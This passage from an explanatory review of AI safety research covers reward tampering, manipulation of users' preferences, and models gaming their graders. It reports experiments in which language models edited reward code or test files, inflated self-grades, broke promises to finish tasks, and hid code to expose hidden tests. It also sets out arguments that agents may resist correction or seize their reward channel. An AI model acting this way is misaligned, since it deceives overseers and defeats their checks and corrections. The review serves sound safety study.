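In the diagram, Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows from the agent's actions and from S to later values of Z. This removes the paths action → Z → reward and action → S → Z → reward. The path action → S → reward remains, so the agent can still do its task. The arrows from Z to S also remain, so the agent can respond to changes in Z that it did not cause.

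Designers can estimate how Z would have developed by simulating a trusted default policy, writing down a rule for how Z usually changes, or holding Z at its present value. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's own action. Several other designs are special cases of this approach. Counterfactual reward functions treat the reward function as the delicate part and simulate a default policy. A current-reward-function agent holds the reward function at its present value. The recommender that is rewarded for the clicks predicted from its users' original preferences holds those preferences fixed.

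Except for effects within a single time step, no experiment can measure the quantity this objective depends on, because nobody can observe the world responding to one action while Z responds to another. To estimate it, designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how the parts of the world are related.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate part. Under the objective, the agent gains nothing by barging and then taking the short way, because it scores the plan as if the person were still blocking the path. The researchers also calculated a second score that subtracts 11 for barging, to reflect what the designers would have wanted. None of the agents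 used this second score.

| Agent | Average reward | Average with the penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third agent sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then takes the short way, since the person is no longer on the path. If the person had fallen in without being pushed, most people would want the agent to take the short way too, though perhaps after helping the person out.

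### Influence without an incentive

An objective that gives an agent no credit for an effect also gives it no penalty for that effect. The barging agent would lose no score if it knocked someone else into the river while taking the long way, because it scores the plan as if everyone had stayed put. A penalty for side effects, by contrast, would give the agent a reason to leave people where they are.

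It therefore makes the agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling and can be used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because these preferences already withstand pressure from many sides. They also point out that stability is hard to prove, although an example can prove that a system is unstable.

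Their second experiment used a simulated recommender system that was unstable by design. Ten types of user choose among ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and come back more often, and users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. The researchers trained twenty recommenders side by side, and every ten steps copies of the most successful replaced the least successful. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become predictable. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as acceptable to influence, and calculated the selection scores using preferences that the recommender had not changed.

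Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating those preferences slowed the drift in users' tastes, and simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two. The recommenders stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. But users' tastes still drifted. Some drift occurred even when the system chose articles at random, and an accurate recommender causes more, even without any incentive to change tastes, because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

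The same thing can happen to a utility learner, as when the father lost his wish to travel after a year of his daughter's questions. Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions remove her reason to cause this change but do not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues note that most earlier work on these methods did not acknowledge the need for stability.

### When the preference itself can change

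Everitt and Hutter assume that the intended task is fixed. If the agent can change what the user wants, direct learning no longer protects against manipulation. Θ* becomes a series of preferences, one for each time, and the diagram acquires the path

first action → user's preference at time 2 → reward at time 2.

This path contains no information link, so changing the preference may be an instrumental goal. Suppose the father's savings can pay for a modest trip, which would satisfy his wish to travel 6 out of 10. If his daughter talks him out of travelling, she can fully satisfy his new wish to stay at home. An agent in her place that scores each moment by the preference he has at that moment would talk him out of travelling, and its beliefs about his wishes would be accurate throughout.

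The problem does not come from faulty learning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence when an AI's actions can change the reward function.

A designer could score everything by the father's *original* wishes. His daughter would then gain nothing by talking him out of travelling, and the path disappears. But if he falls ill and no longer wants to travel, she would still have reason to book the trip. Scoring by the wishes he would have had under a default policy handles the illness better, because he would have fallen ill under that policy too. But this method needs a model of how people's wishes change, and designers might have to expose people to manipulation to learn how it affects them. They must also find a default policy that influences him very little and still reveals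 what he wants. If they already knew which questions were safe and sufficient, they could ask them before switching the agent on.

Path-specific objectives are difficult to apply because designers must decide which of a person's beliefs are delicate. An adviser ought to tell the father that a fund is risky, and the warning works only by changing what he believes. If designers treat all his beliefs as delicate, the adviser gets no credit for warning him. If they treat only his values as delicate, the adviser can influence his values through his factual beliefs, for example by exaggerating the dangers of travel. The recommender experiment avoided this problem because its simulation kept loyalty and preferences in separate variables.

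Designers could also use each round of human feedback to train a new agent. An agent that changed people's minds would then not receive the reward that their new opinions produce. However, people could not correct an agent while it was working, and an agent that cared about its successors could still gain by changing people's minds. It is also unclear whether the changed opinions would be a good guide for the next agent.

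A change-ignoring current-reward-function agent plans as if its present reward function will always apply, so it has no incentive to manipulate users' preferences, even when those preferences can change. A change-considering agent may try to talk users out of wanting to correct it, because their wishes will determine its later goal.

### When wanting to know does harm

Under Claims 4 and 5, the agent still has a reason to gather information about its goal. Designers often want this, because it leads the agent to ask before acting and to repair a broken channel to the user. But the agent can also gather information in undesirable ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user about their preferences, an example Everitt and Hutter mention.

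The more the agent expects to gain from information, the more reward it will give up to get it. Suppose it thinks two tasks are equally likely to be the right one, and doing the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Knowing which is right raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so it will use any method of finding out that reduces its expected reward by less than 0.5. It will therefore read the father's diary if none of the candidate reward functions assigns a value to his privacy, and even if they all value it at 0.3.

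An agent can interrogate people without biasing what it learns. A direct learner with a correct likelihood function would give little weight to answers it had extracted by force, so it would prefer methods that produce reliable evidence, which could include secret surveillance. The theorems about steering do not rule out such surveillance, since it only helps the agent learn faster what it would have learned anyway. Designers would need to restrict how the agent gathers information as well as what it can gain by influencing what it learns.

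### Combining the designs

A direct learner or a counterfactual agent plans for the possibility that its reward function will be revised, so it is more careful about steps that are hard to undo. A change-ignoring agent does not plan for revisions, but it accepts any revision, including one that the other two would dismiss. Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that learns its goal by one of the first two methods but is change-ignoring about changes to *the learning process itself*. If the process starts to go wrong, the user can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent then becomes an ordinary change-ignoring agent, which people can correct by hand.

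One suggestion from 2019 was to apply the same idea to the likelihood function alone, so that a direct learner would not resist people correcting its opinion of the fool. Another was to run several designs together and let them vote on plans or veto one another's.

The combined agent must evaluate its plans using its current learning process, since otherwise it could gain by installing one that would learn a utility function that is easier to satisfy. It has a reason to keep receiving the user's answers, because they are informative, but no such reason to protect the channel through which the user would replace the learning process, and it might damage that channel by accident. To replace the process, the user must also notice that the learning has gone wrong, possibly while the agent is confidently pursuing the wrong goal.

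Both learning methods can require a lot of computation because the agent has to work out what it would learn under every plan it considers. The counterfactual version also has to simulate a second course of events. Everitt and Hutter support the combined design with arguments from their diagrams, and name practical algorithms and experiments as the next step.

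## Whether these analyses predict the behaviour of trained systems

The diagrams and proofs show what an agent would gain if it always chose the plan with the highest expected score. Most engineers use reward to adjust a neural network and then observe what it does, rather than programming that choice directly. Whether the network would tamper with its reward, evaluator or world model depends on what training has led it to pursue, and researchers disagree about that.

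### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents will probably not come to value reward above everything else. He limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the network's choices directly and do not have it predict their outcomes. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, changes the network's parameters after each action by

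learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(action | situation),

where π(action | situation) is the probability the network gave to that action and the baseline is typically an average of past rewards. If the action earned more than usual, the update makes it more probable in similar situations. Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, so the network need not represent reward at all, let alone want it.

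Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to success, such as spotting rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learned what the button does, its training would not yet have strengthened any decisions aimed at getting the button pressed. Like a change-considering agent, it would also have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes in a note, adds that the robot might still want to control the button to stop anyone else from changing its values.

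Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but these theorems, like those of Langlois and Everitt, require endless exploration. Turner replies that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so real agents will not explore this way and may never learn how rewarding the button is.

Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward by arguing that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only when rubbish reaches the bin, training cannot distinguish a robot that wants reward from one that wants rubbish in bins. He compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who aim for it.

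### When a signal could be its own meaning

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach the opposite conclusion about an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They explain their reasoning for a general audience in The Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, using the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that reward follows the number on the box and the hypothesis that it follows the number the camera sees.

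The agent can test these two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent writes a 1 on the paper. If reward depends on the number on the box, the agent still gets 0.6 and has lost almost nothing. If reward depends on what the camera sees, the agent gets 1 and can keep getting it for ever. The reward does come from the camera, so the result always supports the second hypothesis. From then on, the agent tries to protect what the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can always use more energy to make this slightly more secure, which puts it in competition with people for every source of energy.

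In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen explains why designers do not simply tell the agent to improve the world. He says the agent's program has actions to choose and observations to learn from, and there is no clear way to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing between actions.

This argument also applies to agents that define utility over a learned world model. The number in front of the camera is part of the world, just as the floor is, so an agent that has to learn which part of its model the reward refers to could settle on either. Hibbard's written descriptions and direct learning both avoid this by building in a preference for the intended interpretation. Cohen and colleagues assume the agent lacks that preference.

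Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* summarises the paper's assumptions roughly as follows:

- The agent identifies possible goals at least as well as a person would.
- It seeks information rationally when it is uncertain, and has no strong initial bias towards the intended goal.
- Experiments that separate the two hypotheses cost it little.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
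- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest it is possible to win.

The first three concern whether the agent would try to control its reward, and the last two concern whether it could do so if people tried to stop it. The paper also discusses designs that might avoid the problem, including agents that optimize only for the near future and agents that imitate people.

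### What training would have to produce

Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he does not expect trained systems to become more like AIXI as they improve. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training produces agents that predict reward and plan to get it.

In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that training tends to produce systems that seek reward. Once a system understands the world well, the policy "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will usually earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training will come to favour it. The two policies earn the same only if reward matches the task perfectly. For example, if a rater approves 95% of honest answers but 97% of answers chosen to win approval, that small difference pushes every update towards seeking approval.

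The researcher Steve Byrnes replies in the same discussion that an agent may first learn to care about the task if reward and success coincide in its early experience. Once it understands its situation, it might avoid experiences that would teach it to care about reward instead. Lukas Finnveden finds this plausible if reward and success diverge only in rare cases, such as when the agent seizes the reward channel. He finds it less plausible if reward always differs slightly from success, because the agent then cannot avoid experiences that teach it to pursue reward. Human approval usually differs from success in this way.

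The choice of algorithm also matters. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply from the writer gwern, who says that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This is clearly true of a planner whose code adds up predicted rewards, like the standard agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Turner's argument is strongest for networks that have no such calculation built in.

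Language models complicate Turner's argument, and he acknowledged in 2022 that he had not yet analysed them. They are first trained on large amounts of text, so they can already reason about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward optimisation more likely, although he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

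### Early experiments on data and feedback

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied learners that can change the data they later receive. In their simplest test, one action reduces the learner's reward now but improves its situation at the next step. A learner whose objective counts only immediate reward should never take it. Some learners took it anyway, especially when an outer process repeatedly copied the most successful ones, much as in the recommender experiment of Farquhar and colleagues. The copying rewarded influence over later data even though each learner's objective did not. A causal diagram of the learner's objective alone would therefore not show this incentive.

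Researchers at DeepMind built REALab in the same year to study tampering with *feedback*. In most simulations, nothing in the simulated world can interfere with how the learner receives reward. In REALab, feedback depends on the positions of blocks that the agent can push, and standard algorithms learned to move them.

In decoupled approval, which the same group tested in REALab, the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, drawn separately from the same policy. Suppose the agent works or pushes a block with equal probability. The supervisor rates working 1 and pushing 0, but a push adds 2 to the next rating the agent receives.

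| Method | Average feedback on working | Average feedback on pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action taken | 1 | 2 |
| Feedback on a separately drawn action | 2 | 1 |

With ordinary feedback, pushing inflates its own rating, so the agent learns to push. With decoupled feedback, the agent pushes half the time whichever action it requests feedback on, so both ratings rise by 1 on average and working keeps the higher rating. This protection requires pushing to inflate both ratings equally, and an agent that could inflate only the feedback on pushing could still learn to tamper. In the REALab experiments, agents trained with decoupled approval did the task and left the blocks alone.

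Language models can also have access to their reward code as an ordinary file. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, first by flattery and later by altering a checklist. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in well under 1% of tens of thousands of trials, while a version without the earlier training never did. Learning to game milder tasks can evidently lead to reward tampering, but it rarely did in this experiment.

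### Models that grade their own work

A more recent experiment, in Africa and Ting's *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2026), gave language models complete control of the *reward* signal. The paper begins with a short proof. Suppose manipulating the reward always earns the maximum of 1, while no honest action earns more than r < 1 on average. With discount γ, always manipulating is worth 1/(1 − γ), while acting honestly for one step and then optimally is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r for any discount, so the optimal agent always manipulates.

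They then trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the model was rewarded according to how its answer compared with the correct answer or a reference summary. In the second, it also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade it gave itself was its reward. Each run used REINFORCE for 500 rounds.

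On summarisation, Llama's reward in the third arrangement rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed low, at about 0.05. In the first arrangement, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not. Much of it was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and some of the rest may reflect lower accuracy instead of higher grades. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and close to zero or negative otherwise.

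Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat task success and manipulation as two sources of reward to add together. But accuracy added nothing to the reward in this setup, so it seems more likely that Mistral kept a skill that training had not damaged.

The result shows that training will reinforce manipulation when the model tries it and it increases reward. This can happen even if reward is not the model's aim. Each high grade makes further high grades more probable under the REINFORCE formula, much as Turner describes. The researchers did not test whether reward had become an aim, which they could have done by telling the trained model that low grades now earned more reward and checking whether it switched to getting low grades.

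The experiment also suggests how a world model could become biased without a planner choosing to bias it. A self-grade resembles a belief about how well the work went, and reward adjusted the same network that produced the grade. If engineers let belief-based reward adjust the world model as well as the planner, training could make the world model more optimistic in the same way. A world model trained only to predict observations would avoid this.

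### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what a model aims for. It studies models' beliefs about the evaluator, here an automated grader that scores their answers during training. A model that serves its users and one that seeks a high score from its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made models believe that what the grader rewards differs from what users want.

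They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language, and users prefer loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then did coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them.

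A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The main results are differences in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), rather than in percentages, because a share already near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

The documents had to describe two opposed authorities because models otherwise inferred that everyone agreed. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, so it used comprehensions. The researchers preferred documents to prompt instructions because capable models often recognise a stated grader preference as a test and answer accordingly.

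To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to that version's weak training, and note that it still favoured users more than the original model did.

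They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had received safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three points of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of disagreement. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew during training. Preferences among those three changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involved a promise, but uncertain on two of the other sets.

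The promise task also gave the researchers a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then cannot finish its work without it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed these roles. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
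|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Telling the late checkpoint that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, but telling it that the grader rewards finishing changed little. It had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, which suggests that it had already been acting as if finishing was what counted. On a second task, where it could falsify regulatory reports, the late checkpoint was also more sensitive than the early one to what it was told about the grader.

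Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained on coding tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to tamper with their evaluator by editing the test files so that they passed. On short Python tasks, Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Its version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned test files, so gpt-oss-120b in particular seems to have learned something more general than editing them.

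These results count against the idea that reward only produces habits, because a habit of breaking promises should not change so much when the model's beliefs about the grader change. But the measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The models also could not alter the grader in these tests, so a preference for pleasing it does not show that they would prefer to control it. The evidence that the effect grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

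Other evidence comes from evaluations that models can inspect or interfere with. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

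Reading a grader or exposing hidden tests gives a model information about its evaluator but does not change the evaluator. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, and when it pushed the network's activity away from that representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Information about the grader was therefore helping this model earn reward.

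### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments gives an agent both a utility function defined over a learned world model and the ability to alter that model. In the closest experiment with a utility learner, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on a grid to choose which parent to ask, but they wrote the agent's learning rule by hand.

Researchers could adapt the rocks-and-diamonds grid to test the claims about world models. Suppose the agent's utility is the number of diamonds that its model places in the goal area at the end. A new tile alters the model so that it mistakes rocks for diamonds. An agent that stays off the tile can bring in three diamonds. After stepping on it, the agent will bring in ten rocks and believe that they are diamonds. The three main designs should then behave differently:

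| How the agent scores a plan | Stay off the tile | Step on it | What the agent would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the model it will have later | 3 | 10 | Up to 7 to reach the tile |
| With its present model, considering changes to itself | 3 | 0 | Up to 3 to avoid the tile |
| With its present model, ignoring such changes | 3 | 3 | Nothing either way |

Researchers could tell these designs apart by penalizing the agent slightly for reaching the tile in some trials and for avoiding it in others. The simulator would count the real diamonds, so the result would not depend on the agent's beliefs. A second tile could install a more accurate model that labels its outputs differently, to test whether a change-considering agent refuses improvements.

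The agent's model would have to predict what the tile does, since an agent that doesn't know the effect would look the same as one that ignores changes to itself. The researchers should also check that the model's other predictions are accurate, because otherwise the agent might step on the tile through ordinary model exploitation. In one version of the agent, reward should not directly adjust the world model, so that any bias in the model must come from the agent's actions.

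Researchers could test Turner's argument by letting some agents step on the tile during training while others only learn about it from observation. If reward produces only habits, only the first group should seek out the tile. After training, researchers could move the tile's effect to another square and let the agents observe the change. An agent acting from habit would return to the old square, while one that plans to alter its model would go to the new one.
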